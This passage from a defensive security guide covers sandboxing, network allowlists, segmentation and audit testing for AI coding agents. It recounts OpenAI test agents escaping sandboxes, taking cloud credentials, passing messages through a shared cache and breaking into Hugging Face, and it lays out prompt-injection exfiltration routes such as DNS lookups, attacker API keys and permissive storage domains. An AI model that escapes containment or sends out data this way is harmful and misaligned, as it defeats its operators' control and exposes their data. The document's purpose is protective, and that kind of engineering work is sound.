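| Claude Managed Agents | Any host, apart from a safety blocklist | Pluto Security, Anthropic |
| Cursor cloud agents | Any host | Cursor |

The last three allow access to the public internet by default. Cursor's agents also run every terminal command without approval, and Cursor warns that an injected instruction could cause an agent to upload code to a malicious site. Pluto Security found the open default in Managed Agents in April 2026 by following the quick-start instructions. Anthropic's current guide recommends limited networking unless the agent must visit sites that can't be listed in advance, but developers who skip that page may miss this advice.

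A default list of allowed domains can still let data out. Claude Code's Trusted level includes `*.amazonaws.com`, `storage.googleapis.com` and `gist.github.com`, all of which host strangers' content. By Cursor's reasoning about S3, `*.amazonaws.com` lets the agent reach every bucket in every region. Codex's "Common dependencies" preset includes about 70 domains, and PromptArmor says researchers have demonstrated ways to get data out through it that still work. These presets make installations succeed, but an operator who handles confidential code should treat them as a starting point and delete most of the entries.

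Stricter settings also have exceptions. At Claude Code's "None" level, GitHub operations and the connection to Anthropic's API still work, and enabled MCP connectors send their traffic through Anthropic's servers. Cursor's "Allowlist only" mode still permits Cursor's own services and the code hosts. Kiro's *Internet Access* describes three levels and a custom list for the Kiro Web coding agent. The lowest level is "Connections access only". The operator has to include these exceptions when working out what an agent compromised by prompt injection could reach.

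### An allowlist for the bug-fixing agent

The developer at the online shop needs three services for her agent: a model API, a mirror of the npm package registry and GitHub. If she allows them by host name alone, the agent could send data out through any of them. The proxy therefore decrypts requests to all three and applies narrower rules.

| Entry | What could still leave | Rule that closes it |
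|---|---|---|
| `api.anthropic.com` | Files, under an attacker's key | Allow only POST `/v1/messages`; remove any key the agent sends and add the shop's |
| `api.anthropic.com` | Data in an address that Anthropic's servers fetch | Refuse headers and fields that turn on server-side tools |
| `packages.shop.example` | A new package, published with an attacker's token | Allow only GET and HEAD; remove any token |
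| `packages.shop.example` | Data hidden in the name of a requested package | Have the mirror refuse names outside its approved list without asking the public registry |
| `github.com` and `api.github.com` | Code pushed to an attacker's repository | Allow only paths under `/shop/website` and `/repos/shop/website`, with the shop's token |
| `github.com` and `api.github.com` | Text in a comment or pull request, if the repository is public | Hold it until a filter or a person has checked it |
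| Every other name | Data in a DNS lookup | Give the sandbox no DNS |

The first entry may be unnecessary. If the agent's loop runs outside the sandbox, as in Managed Agents and the current version of Cowork, only the commands run inside, and they don't need to call the model. Leaving `api.anthropic.com` off the sandbox's list would then prevent the Cowork attack without decryption. The same applies to Claude Code on her laptop, where only shell commands go through the sandbox.

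The mirror needs security updates promptly, because OpenAI's models escaped a restricted sandbox in July 2026 by exploiting a flaw in a package cache. For GitHub, she can copy the approach of Claude Code's cloud proxy, which reaches only the repositories attached to a session and allows pushes only to the current working branch. She leaves `gist.github.com` off the list.

Data can still leak to the model provider, which receives everything in the context, and to anyone who can read what the agent writes to the repository. The second risk is small if only the shop's staff can open the repository.

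### What a strict list breaks

The most common failure is a program that ignores the proxy settings. In the forum thread *Codex internet access not working*, users had turned on internet access, but their tests still failed with a "network unreachable" error. One reply explained that requests made with Node's built-in fetch function need the proxy setting. Transparent redirection like Vercel's avoids this problem. According to Anthropic's documentation, Bun, a JavaScript tool, has trouble fetching packages through its cloud proxy, and Docker and the file-watching program `watchman` don't work in the laptop sandbox.

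Restricting requests also blocks some legitimate work. `npm audit`, which checks packages for known flaws, sends a POST request, so the mirror's GET-only rule stops it. The developer could allow that one path or run the check outside the sandbox. An agent that needs a new package partway through a task has to wait until someone adds it to the mirror. The delay is annoying on a quick prototype but probably worth it on the shop's live code.

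Decrypting traffic can weaken the sandbox. According to PromptArmor's *Claude managed-settings.json · Codex requirements.toml*, programs written in Go, such as `gh` and `terraform`, can't verify an intercepting proxy's certificate on a Mac unless the developer turns on "weaker network isolation". That setting could let data leave the sandbox. Mac developers who depend on those tools may do better to run them in a Linux virtual machine.

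Most of this evidence comes from documentation and complaints, which show that tasks break but not how often. The greater danger is that someone who has lost an hour to a blocked download is likely to choose full access and forget to change it back. Clear errors help prevent this. Managed Agents, for example, return a refusal that names the blocked host, so the developer can add that one host to the list if the task needs it.

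## Limiting which internal systems the agent can reach

A sandbox on a company's network can often connect to the company's own machines as well as to the internet. An attacker who controls the agent may therefore first try to move to another machine on that network, which security engineers call lateral movement. The attacker can move from one system to the next if the network allows the connection or if a credential found on one system gives access to another.

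Suppose the company with 20,000 customer tokens also runs a bug-fixing agent on its internal network. An instruction injected through a bug report makes the agent try nearby addresses, and it finds a build server whose management page has no login because only staff were expected to open it. The build server's settings contain the password for the production database, which the attacker uses to reach the customer records. The list of permitted outside hosts doesn't prevent this because the agent is connecting to internal systems.

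### Dividing the network

Segmentation means dividing a network so that each machine can reach only the systems it needs. For agents, the work goes in this order.

**1. Group the agents** by the data they handle and the trust they need. Trust depends on who writes the text that an agent reads and on what the agent can change. The company might end up with four groups:

| Group | Text it reads | What it can change | Internal systems it needs |
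|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixer | Bug reports from anyone | One code repository | Package cache, credential broker |
| Customer assistant | One customer's email and calendar | That customer's accounts | Credential broker |
| Sales reporter | Requests from staff | Nothing | Read-only copy of the orders database |
| Operations agent | Alerts and logs | Production servers | Deployment service |

An agent that reads strangers' text shouldn't share a network group with one that can change production, even if the same team runs both. The operations agent is hard to place because it reads website logs, and any visitor to a website can choose some of the text in its logs.

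**2. The operator should separate each group** from production and from the other groups. Each group can have its own subnet (a section of the network with its own rules), but a separate cloud account is better because it also separates permissions. Sandboxes within a group rarely need to connect to each other, so the operator should block those connections too. Kubernetes lets every container in a cluster connect to every other by default, and rules that block these connections have no effect unless the cluster's network software enforces them.

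**3. Each permitted connection should have its own rule** that specifies the source, destination, port and direction. For example, a rule could allow the bug fixer to open connections to the package cache on port 443. Allowing the agent network to reach the whole services network is too broad, because the rule would also cover any service added later. The destination should also check the caller's workload identity, since addresses can be reassigned. The permitted services need rules for their own connections too. A package cache has to contact the public registry, but it has no reason to contact the database.

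**4. Block everything else**, starting with the private address ranges:

| Range | What is usually there |
|---|---|
| `192.168.0.0/16` | The machines of a household or small office |
| `10.0.0.0/8` and `172.16.0.0/12` | A larger company's own machines |
| `127.0.0.0/8` | The machine that makes the request |
| `169.254.0.0/16` | Most clouds' metadata services |
| `100.64.0.0/10` | Some VPNs and cloud services |
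| `fc00::/7`, `fe80::/10`, `::1` | The IPv6 equivalents |

The proxy also needs to block requests for `127.0.0.1`. A container can safely connect to its own `127.0.0.1`, but if the proxy carries out a request for that address, the request reaches the proxy's machine. Operators tend to write careful rules for IPv4 and forget IPv6, so turning IPv6 off is simplest if the agent doesn't need it.

Besides network rules, *Network and Resource Isolation in AI Sandboxes*, by munamwasi, jubos and masterfung, recommends limits on processor time, memory and storage. These limits keep a runaway agent from using up resources that other workloads on the same machine need.

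This takes a company days, mostly spent finding out what the new rules have broken. The developer at the online shop has much less to do, because her laptop shares a network with only a router, a printer and perhaps a file server, and her agent needs none of them. If she runs the agent in a virtual machine, a few rules on the host will block its access to them.

### The cloud metadata service

Cloud companies run a metadata service that every virtual machine can query at a fixed address, usually `169.254.169.254`. A program can use it to look up the machine's name and region, and to get temporary credentials for the machine's role, which is the set of cloud permissions the operator has attached to the machine.

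The service identifies the machine, not the program, so any process that can reach the address can get the credentials, including a script the agent has just written.

On AWS, the original version of the instance metadata service returned credentials in response to one ordinary web request, so an attacker who could make a program on the machine fetch a URL could get them without running any code there. The newer version, IMDSv2, requires a program to get a session token with one kind of request and present it in a second. This stops most such attacks, but not an agent with a shell, which can send both requests.

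The operator can close the service to agents in several ways, and it makes sense to combine them:

- **Attach no role** to machines that run sandboxes. The service then has no credentials to give out. This is the most reliable method, though it isn't possible if the machine itself needs cloud access.
- **Block the address** from the sandbox, with a rule on the host. Blocking the whole `169.254.0.0/16` range also covers the separate addresses that AWS uses for containers' credentials. Some addresses are elsewhere. Alibaba Cloud uses `100.100.100.200`, and Azure has a second service at `168.63.129.16`, which looks like a public address and so needs its own rule.
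- **Require IMDSv2 with a hop limit of 1.** The hop limit is the number of network devices that a response can pass through. At 1, the response reaches the machine but not a container behind the machine's internal network. A container that shares the host's network still gets it.
- **Narrow the role** in case the other measures fail.

An incident in July 2026 provides some evidence for the last point. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents took temporary credentials from the metadata service on Hugging Face's servers. On one server, the credentials let an agent read the details of that server and its container, but the cluster denied its requests to list other resources or read stored secrets. Agents with other credentials got much further, so the narrow role blocked one route but did not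 stop the intrusion.

### Where MCP servers run

A local MCP server runs on the user's machine, usually outside the sandbox and with the user's full rights. The agent's own commands may be unable to read `~/.ssh` or connect to the office file server, but the MCP server can do both.

The access an agent gains through a server depends on the server's tools. A calendar server with three fixed operations adds little access, while one that opens any file, runs shell commands or fetches any address removes most of the sandbox's protection. Even a server with harmless tools may have a flaw or receive a malicious update, and an attacker who exploits either one gains access to the user's account.

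| Where the server runs | What an attacker gets by taking it over |
|---|---|
| On the laptop, as the user | The user's files, logged-in tools and local network |
| In the agent's sandbox | Whatever the agent can reach, plus the server's credential |
| In its own container or virtual machine | One credential and one service |
| At another company | The credential and the requests, but nothing on the user's machine |

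A separate container is usually the best place for a tool server that holds a credential. The agent can connect only to the server, and the server can connect only to the service it was written for. Each server takes some setup, and this doesn't work for a server that has to control a program on the user's desktop. Servers without a credential can run in the agent's sandbox.

A server that listens on a network port must require a login, even if it accepts only connections from the same machine. Any program on the machine can connect to that port, and a malicious web page open in the browser may be able to as well. Servers that communicate through standard input and output avoid this risk because only the program that started them can use them.

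If the shop developer wants her agent to look up orders, she could put a database MCP server in a container, give it a database user that can only read the orders table, and let it connect only to the database.

### Counting what a compromised agent can reach

An operator can check a design by drawing a graph with an arrow for each permitted connection and a dot for each system, such as the agent, a package cache, a build server, a database or a metadata service. A system counts as reachable if an attacker can send it a request from a system they control or get into it with a credential they have found.

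On a flat (unsegmented) network, each of the four machines can open connections to the other three and to the metadata service, for a total of 4 × 3 + 4 = 16 possible connections. An attacker who starts in the agent can reach all four other systems without breaking into anything else.

After segmentation, only five arrows are left:

| From | To | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Package cache | Install packages |
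| Build server | Package cache | Install packages |
| Build server | Database | Change the tables when the software changes |
| Package cache | Metadata service | Get credentials for its cloud storage |
| Build server | Metadata service | Get credentials for deployment |

Only one of these arrows starts at the agent, so the count falls from four to one.

Suppose the attacker takes over the package cache through a flaw in it. The attacker can then also reach the metadata service, for a total of two systems. The build server opens connections to the cache, but the cache can't open any back. Someone looking at the network map would conclude that the database is safe.

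Stored credentials let the attacker reach all four systems again, despite the segmentation rules. The metadata service gives out the credentials for the cache's role, which has overly broad permissions and can manage every cloud resource in the account, including jobs on the build server. The attacker can start such a job through the cloud company's public API, where the segmentation rules don't apply. The job runs the attacker's commands on the build server, which has the database password in its settings and is allowed to connect to the database.

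| Situation | Reachable systems | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Flat network | All | 4 |
| Segmented | Cache | 1 |
| Segmented, cache compromised, connections only | Cache, metadata service | 2 |
| The same, with stored credentials | All | 4 |

The attacker needed a software flaw only to enter the cache. Every later step used a valid credential over a permitted connection.

Searching the cache's disk for secrets wouldn't have revealed this either, because a machine with workload identity has no cloud password on its disk. Let *N* be the set of connections, *K* the set of access that credentials give, and *R*(*S*) everything the attacker can reach from the cache by following the arrows in a set *S*. Then *R*(*N* ∪ *K*) can be larger than *R*(*N*) and *R*(*K*) combined, because the attacker can alternate between the two kinds of arrow. Here *R*(*N*) contains the cache and the metadata service, *R*(*K*)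 only the cache, and *R*(*N* ∪ *K*) everything.

Restricting the cache's role to its own storage would bring the count back to two. Moving the database password from the build server's settings to a vault would help less, because the attacker's job could fetch it from the vault just as a real job does.

There is one more arrow, because the build server downloads packages from the cache and runs the code in them. An attacker who compromised the cache could alter a package and get onto the build server without opening a connection to it. To prevent this, the build server should check each package's hash against one recorded in the code repository. Most package managers can save these hashes in a "lockfile". Without this check, the count is four regardless of what the cache's role permits.

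For a real network, the operator can draw the extra arrows from the inventory of credentials, each from the place where a credential is stored to the system it opens. The operator can count the reachable systems on paper if the network has only five, but for 500, a short script can start at the agent, add every system that an arrow leads to, and repeat until it finds no new ones. The operator should repeat the count for each permitted service, assuming each time that the attacker has taken over that service.

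### OpenAI's test environment

The July 2026 incident happened while OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. The models ran in sandboxes with no direct internet access and without some of OpenAI's usual safeguards. The sandboxes were allowed to reach a package cache, and an unknown flaw in that cache gave the agents a route to the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were looking for solutions to their test when they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

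An early account, *OpenAI and Hugging Face Security Incident* (Borah, 2026), describes the cache as the sandbox's only permitted network path. The later technical report adds that OpenAI could also give some workloads a web cache, which fetched pages under central controls, so not every sandbox was limited to one permitted service.

Even after one agent gained root in the virtual machine around its container, the ordinary outbound network controls blocked its direct attempt to reach the internet. The weak point was the exception in those controls. OpenAI had also given many workloads the same credential for the cache, and agents that were supposed to work separately used it to leave each other messages there.

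On July 5 and 6, OpenAI blocked the vulnerable paths it had found in the cache, removed the shared credential from new workloads and restricted the requests that agents could send. Tests resumed on July 7, and by the next day agents were back on the internet despite these fixes.

On July 20, once it understood what was happening, OpenAI cut off all outbound access from these sandboxes and required them to run in small virtual machines. It also removed the package cache from the environment. Since then, it has been building a design that assumes any single workload, service or machine may already be compromised. Four parts of that design relate to segmentation.

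High-risk code now has one set of network limits at the sandbox and another in the surrounding cluster. The benefit of having two layers depends on how independent they are. If each layer fails one time in 100 and the failures are unrelated, both fail together one time in 10,000. If a fifth of each layer's failures come from a shared cause, such as a stolen administrator account, both fail together about one time in 500.

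Two layers can also fail together if both allow the same service. For example, if both allow the same package cache, an attacker who exploits a flaw in the cache gets past both, so adding a second layer would not have been enough in July.

OpenAI now requires high-risk or untrusted code from its models to run in virtual machines. The Stack reports that the company preferred them to containers and gVisor because each small virtual machine has its own kernel. Virtual machines wouldn't have closed the route through the package cache, but they do guard against a later stage of the incident, when agents escaped a container through a known flaw in the shared kernel. That container belonged to the package cache, not to an agent, so services around the sandboxes need the same isolation.

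**Hardened shared services.** OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can still use. It has also banned high-risk workloads from reaching the internet "transitively", meaning through another system. The ban applies to whole paths, and an operator can use the count described above to test it. These workloads may still use a cached internet service for specific jobs, so that service must withstand whatever the agents try.

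An operator with fewer resources could split a package cache into two machines. The first downloads approved packages from the public registry and copies them to the second on a schedule. The second serves them to the agents, read-only, and has no outbound connections, so an agent that exploited a flaw in it could not use it to reach other systems. As with the shop's mirror, agents would have to wait for new packages.

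During the incident, agents obtained credentials for OpenAI's cloud and used them to create new entry points from the internet to the research environment. A firewall is of limited use if an attacker can create a route around it. OpenAI now enforces its limits with network gateways and independent firewalls, and has added controls to stop workloads and compromised services from changing their own boundaries or creating new outbound paths.

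In an ordinary cloud setup, the operator can get much the same effect by keeping the network in a separate account that no workload can administer. An organization-wide rule can also forbid new public addresses, routes and load balancers (which pass traffic from the internet to internal machines). On AWS, such a rule applies even to the administrators of the accounts it covers.

OpenAI says several of these changes are still in progress, so it is too early to say how well they work. But the argument for them is that each addresses a specific failure in July.

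It is less clear how far other operators need to go. GitLab (2026) argues that the same structure exists in any workload that runs code behind a list of permitted destinations, including build machines and networked tool servers. Rapid7 similarly treats package mirrors and build systems as part of the security boundary when they sit between an agent and the internet. Both companies sell security products, but they are right about the structure.

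OpenAI's agents were unusually persistent and ran without production safeguards. In its preliminary experiments, the instructions and software from its Codex product cut the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure to less than 1% of the original rate. A small company's coding agent is much less likely to try this on its own. An injected instruction could still push it to try, and the easiest precautions take little work: a separate credential for each workload and a read-only cache that can connect only to the registry.

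### The AI tool in the Binance theft

In October 2026, human attackers used a company's own AI tool to move between its machines. They stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, and EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) describe the route, based on Binance's own findings:

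1. In September, a fake recruiter persuaded an engineer to download a coding test to his work computer. The test contained malware.
2. On October 20, the attackers used that computer and an internal AI tool to reach the computers of two engineers who worked on Binance's wallets.
3. On one of these, they found a token that allowed its holder to deploy containers.
4. On October 29, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs transactions from Binance's wallets. In the first four minutes, 233 million units of the currency XRP left five wallets.

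Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the next day, found no evidence that a wallet's private key had leaked. The attackers didn't need the key because they could get the signing service to approve their transfers.

The published findings on the AI tool's access show only that it helped the attackers get to those two computers. Neither Constantin nor EconoTimes explains what the tool normally did, what permissions it had, or whether the attackers injected instructions into it or just used it through the engineer's login.

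EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (2026) reports that Binance co-CEO Yi He has since said the company loosened some employees' permissions while introducing AI. InternetUA's *Binance пов’язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ* (2026), citing Yahoo Finance, reports that she said the theft may be linked to overly broad access for internal AI tools. It adds that the final technical cause is still unknown.

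In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues that the victim's AI tool was the only new element in the theft and that the other steps were familiar and needed no model. One of those steps involved an overly broad deployment permission. If he is right, a narrower token might have stopped the theft even with the AI tool unchanged.

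A plain network map would probably have missed this route. The deployment token was a credential that gave an engineer's computer access to the systems that run Binance's services, and the AI tool gave one employee's computer access to two others. If a company's internal AI tool can act on staff computers with its own permissions, anyone who hijacks one user's session may be able to reach all of those computers. The tool should act only where the person using it also has permission, as with the shared agents described earlier. The permission to deploy containers beside a signing service should be separate from other deployment rights, and no laptop should hold it permanently.

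Binance says it has rebuilt the wallet system and the AI tool and disabled the affected credentials. It is also limiting employees to the information their jobs require and setting up sandboxes for company devices.

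## Testing the storage and the network limits

A network map shows what traffic the operator meant to allow, which may differ from what the software allows. A single forbidden request would have revealed the Claude Code flaw that opened the proxy to all traffic when it was set to block everything. An auditor can send a useful set of such requests from inside the sandbox in an afternoon, using credentials that would be useless if stolen.

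### Preparing the test

Suppose the online shop's head of engineering wants to test the bug-fixing agent's sandbox, broker and proxy before the agent starts running overnight. The test needs a disposable copy of the sandbox with the same rules but no real credentials. Aident AI also recommends keeping the logs outside the sandbox, where a compromised process can't erase them, and choosing in advance a person who can cut off the network.

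The auditor gives the broker a dummy key that begins with `AUDIT7`, then sets up a few servers:

- `keyed.audit.example` is on the proxy's allowlist. The broker adds the dummy key to GET requests for this server, which accepts no other key.
- `plain.audit.example` is also on the allowlist, but the broker has no key for it.
- `denied.audit.example` is not on the allowlist.
- A server at a private address stands in for the office file server.
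- A name server for `canary.example` records every lookup under that name.

The web servers record the headers they receive but never repeat them in a reply, because a reply containing the key would carry it into the sandbox.

The auditor should write down the expected results before running anything. Otherwise it is easy to assume that the rule caused an unexplained timeout.

| | Test from inside the sandbox | Expected result |
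|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search the environment of every readable process, and the home, temporary and settings folders, for `AUDIT7` | No match |
| 2 | Repeat the search for `AUDIT0`, a harmless string planted in one variable and one file | Both copies found |
| 3 | Print a request to `keyed.audit.example` with `curl -v` | The placeholder appears, not the key |
| 4 | Send that request | It succeeds, and the server's log shows the dummy key |
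| 5 | Send a DELETE request to the same server | The broker refuses it, and the log shows nothing |
| 6 | Send a GET request to `plain.audit.example` | It succeeds, and the log shows no key |
| 7 | Follow a redirect from `keyed.audit.example` to `plain.audit.example` | The second server's log shows no key |
| 8 | Call `denied.audit.example`, through the proxy and directly | Both calls fail, and the log shows nothing |
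| 9 | Call `169.254.169.254`, through the proxy and directly | The metadata service doesn't answer |
| 10 | Call the private server, through the proxy and directly | Both calls fail, and the log shows nothing |
| 11 | Look up a new name under `canary.example` | The lookup fails, and the name server's log shows nothing |
| 12 | Call an allowed name that the auditor has pointed at the private server | The broker refuses it, and the private server's log shows nothing |

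### Calls that must succeed and calls that must fail

A sandbox with no network, a broken certificate or a misspelled proxy address would pass every test in which a call has to fail. The successful call to `keyed.audit.example` rules out these faults because it shows that the network, the proxy and the broker were all working at the time. Calls that should succeed are positive controls, and calls that should fail are negative controls. An unrestricted sandbox would pass the positive controls here and fail the negative ones.

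The searches also need a positive control, the planted `AUDIT0` string. A search that finds no secrets may have skipped the folder or misread the file, in which case it would also miss the string.

The test includes `plain.audit.example` because the proxy can hide a fault in the broker. If the proxy allows only the host with a key, the test can't show whether the broker would send that key to the wrong host.

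The positive control for the private server and the metadata service has to run on the host, since nothing in the sandbox should reach either. If the host can't reach the private server, the server may be switched off. The developer's laptop has no metadata service, so a timeout there doesn't show that the sandbox blocked the request, and the auditor should mark that test as not applicable until the agent moves to the cloud.

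Aident AI's sample test calls the metadata address with curl's `--fail` option and counts any error as a block. But an AWS machine that requires IMDSv2 answers a plain request with error 401, so the test would report a block even though the sandbox can reach the service. A better test prints the status code with `curl -s -o /dev/null -m 3 -w '%{http_code}'`, which gives `000` if nothing answered.

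The auditor must take the DNS result from the name server's log, because a lookup can carry data out even if no answer comes back. Each test should use a new name so that no cache can answer the lookup. The auditor should also request a new name through the proxy, because a proxy that looks up names before checking the allowlist leaks them just as open DNS does.

The last test in the table is a simple version of DNS rebinding. In the full attack, a domain name resolves to a harmless public address when the broker checks it, then to a private one when the broker connects. The auditor can reproduce this with a name server that gives a different answer to each lookup. A broker that connects to the same address it checked will pass.

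The auditor should run every command the way the agent runs its own, once as the agent's ordinary user and once as root, since an attacker may gain root. Any MCP server outside the sandbox needs a separate run of the tests, because the sandbox's rules don't cover it. A search for `AUDIT7` finds only the dummy key, so the auditor should also search the sandbox's image for real credentials, using the keyword list from the inventory.

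For each test, Aident AI advises saving the command, time, policy version, expected and actual results, and a log reference. It recommends repeating the tests after any change to the base image, network rules, proxy or broker.

### The Corvic vault

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind on Corvic Security Vault, a credential broker. Corvic AI makes the vault and employs all five researchers. The agent's code names a connector, such as GitHub, and the vault adds the credential to requests for that connector's host.

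The researchers ran two experiments on September 27, 2026, in the platform's Python sandbox. The first had one connector, for FRED, an economic database run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, and the second had one for GitHub. The researchers predicted a yes-or-no result for each probe beforehand.

A search of the sandbox found no credentials in its 20 environment variables, the process's environment file or 12 well-known file paths. In the second experiment, a request for the current GitHub user returned an identity, although the code had supplied no authorization header.

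The researchers also called echo services, public sites that send back whatever they receive. Three of these returned no authorization header and nothing that looked like a token. OpenAI's API replied that authentication was missing. This is more informative than a plain refusal, because a service that had received a GitHub token would more likely have called it invalid. Requests to the metadata services of AWS and Google Cloud timed out after six seconds, but both use the same address, so this was close to a single test.

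| Area | Probes | Met the expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Credential added only for its own host | 5 | 5 |
| Process environment | 2 | 2 |
| Files and mounted folders | 2 | 2 |
| No disclosure to other sites | 2 | 2 |
| Credential invisible to the code | 2 | 2 |
| Cloud metadata | 2 | 2 |
| Authorized call works | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **16** | **16** |

The FRED connector didn't work because the vault was configured to put the key in an authorization header, but FRED expects it in the web address. FRED returned a missing-key error, and no credential leaked. Kenney and colleagues scored functionality and security separately, and they report the failure as evidence that storing keys centrally doesn't ensure a correct configuration.

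The failure also weakens the first experiment. Its requests reached other sites, so the network was working, but it did not show that the vault added a key to any request. The echo services would have returned the same clean results if the vault never added keys. The evidence that a working key stays with its own host therefore comes from the second experiment, which called two echo services and one unrelated API.

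The sandbox could also reach several public sites unrelated to its task. Under the shop's plan, that would count as a failure, because an agent could send a customer list to any of them. Kenney and colleagues don't claim that the sandbox limits outgoing traffic, and they recommend including an allowlist in deployment.

They did not test redirects, DNS rebinding, MCP sessions, browser tools, the capture of refreshed OAuth tokens or a permitted service controlled by an attacker. Their probes also did not include private addresses or DNS lookups. They did not verify how the vault encrypts stored credentials, separates customers or controls its own administrators. Several of the broker failures described earlier involved redirects and host matching, so the probes missed some of the most likely weak points.

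Corvic's sixteen probes of its own product are weak evidence about other systems. Its staff knew how the product worked, chose the probes, and ran them on one day in their own account, and nobody tried to break in. Another company's broker has different code and different mistakes. The researchers acknowledge most of these limits and call the study a functional check, not a certification. The design is still worth copying, and much of it takes little effort to run against any broker.

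### What a vault leaves unsolved

Kenney and colleagues also scored eight threats with and without the vault. They rated likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplied the two, so the highest possible score is 25.

| Threat | Without the vault | With the vault |
|---|---|---|
| Connector with excessive permissions | 20 | 15 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| Reuse of a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
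| Leak through logs or errors | 16 | 8 |
| Misconfigured connector | 9 | 6 |
| Secret pasted into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Credential sent to another site | 20 | 4 |
| Credential found in the sandbox | 20 | 4 |

These numbers are the vendor's judgments, not measurements, and a different team could easily give different ones. But the vendor has a reason to make the vault look good, and it still concedes in the top row that the vault barely helps. A token with write permission keeps it when the token comes from a vault, as PocketOS's Railway token would have.

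The researchers say injection is one of the two threats that improve least, but by their own scores it falls 13 points, more than the scores of four other threats. It does still have the second-highest score after the drop.

### What a run of clean results proves

Some tests give different results on different runs. For example, an agent may follow a planted instruction once in 50 runs, or a sandbox may occasionally start a moment before its firewall rules load. For such tests, the auditor can calculate how much evidence a series of clean results provides.

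Let *p* be the probability that something forbidden gets through in one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of *n* clean results in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

A higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

| Clean trials | Exact upper bound | 3/*n* |
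|---|---|---|
| 16 | 17.1% | 18.8% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |

The 3.7% limit reported for CapSeal's 100 trials is a little higher, apparently because it comes from a two-sided interval.

The first row does not apply to the Corvic vault. Kenney and colleagues point out that no confidence interval is meaningful for probes they picked deliberately. They ran 16 different probes, most of them once, and a fixed rule gives the same result every time. For the same reason, calling a blocked address 300 times from one running sandbox is closer to one trial than to 300. Starting the sandbox 300 times and calling the address in the first second of each run is a better test, because the way the rules load can vary between starts.

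The formula also assumes that the attacker's attempts resemble the auditor's, but an adaptive attacker chooses the attempts most likely to work. Suppose a firewall leaves one of its 65,535 ports open by mistake. An auditor who tries 300 ports at random has a 99.5% chance of missing it, and would then report that at most about 1% are open. That is correct, since the true share is 0.0015%, but an attacker who tries every port still gets out. Similarly, the zero-byte flaw in Claude Code's proxy could be triggered with one crafted host name, but testing ordinary names would never have revealed it.

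The auditor should test every case where practical, as with ports, and otherwise start with tricks that have defeated other products. Passing is also weak evidence that the limits will stop an attacker who keeps looking for gaps. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were back on the internet a day after testing resumed with the known routes closed.

Because an attacker can retry, tests with injected instructions need far more than 300 clean runs. The auditor would need about 58,000 clean runs to be 95% confident that an attacker with 1,000 independent attempts has at most a 5% chance of succeeding at least once. Few operators will pay for that, which is a good reason to put most of the effort into limits that don't depend on the model.

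### What current guidance asks an organization to show

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint guidance from six cybersecurity agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies, announced it on May 1. The guidance recommends giving each agent its own cryptographic identity and the fewest permissions it needs, replacing permanent secrets with credentials that expire when the job ends, and separating high-risk agents from other systems. It also recommends regular penetration tests and checks of whether an agent can get around its safeguards.

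The guidance doesn't explain how to run any of these tests or what result is good enough. The agencies concede that methods for evaluating agents are immature, and that gaps in them make reliable validation "nearly impossible". They also warn that a model may behave differently when it is being evaluated. This makes any count of how often an agent obeys injected instructions less certain, but it doesn't affect the test plan above, because the auditor sends those requests and no model takes part. Until methods improve, the agencies want organizations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive.

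*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), published by a nonprofit that issues guidance on software security, lists ten main risks for agents. It describes the third, identity and privilege abuse, as leaked credentials that let agents operate far beyond their intended scope. The list names risks, so an organization still has to decide what evidence would show that it has dealt with one.

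LatticeFlow's *OWASP / Agentic Top 10*, the company's adaptation of the OWASP list, derives 41 controls from the ten risks and links some of the controls to automated checks for Claude Managed Agents. Two of its four controls against identity abuse have such checks, one for short-lived credentials in a vault and one for leaks between sessions. The other two, which cover repeated permission checks and permissions gained through delegation, have no automated checks.

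The check on outgoing traffic verifies that the environment restricts the network to an allowlist. By that description, a list containing `*.amazonaws.com` would pass, although it lets the agent reach an attacker's storage. Another check, on whether the system validates tool output, always fails because the product doesn't support this validation, so an organization can't get a perfect score. OWASP has since adopted a standard for enforcing rules while an agent runs, the *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*. It gives an auditor more to inspect, but the rules still need testing.

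NIST is the furthest behind. Its SP 800-53 catalogue lists security controls for any computer system, and an overlay adapts them to one kind of system. The project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, lists planned overlays for single agents and groups of agents, but had no draft of either when NIST updated it in October 2026.

The most detailed text so far is an outline for predictive AI, such as software that forecasts when a machine will break down. In it, NIST (2026) puts the agent volume last of five and expects to finish the series of overlays in 2027 if resources allow. NIST asks for minimum permissions and suggests separate identities for separate services. The outline also describes exfiltration tests, but these check whether a model's training data can be extracted, not whether a token can be stolen. Use of the overlays is voluntary.

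| | Australian Signals Directorate and partners | LatticeFlow's version of OWASP's list | NIST's outline for predictive AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Minimum for each task | Minimum for each tool | Minimum for people, services and models |
| Credential lifetime | Ends with the job | Short, one task | Not specified |
| Network | Isolation and segmentation | Allowlist for outgoing traffic | Protection against extraction of the model or its data |
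| Testing | Regular penetration tests and red teaming | Automated checks for some controls | Penetration tests proposed; exfiltration tests as often as the data warrants |
| Pass mark | None | Pass or fail for each check | Left to the organization |

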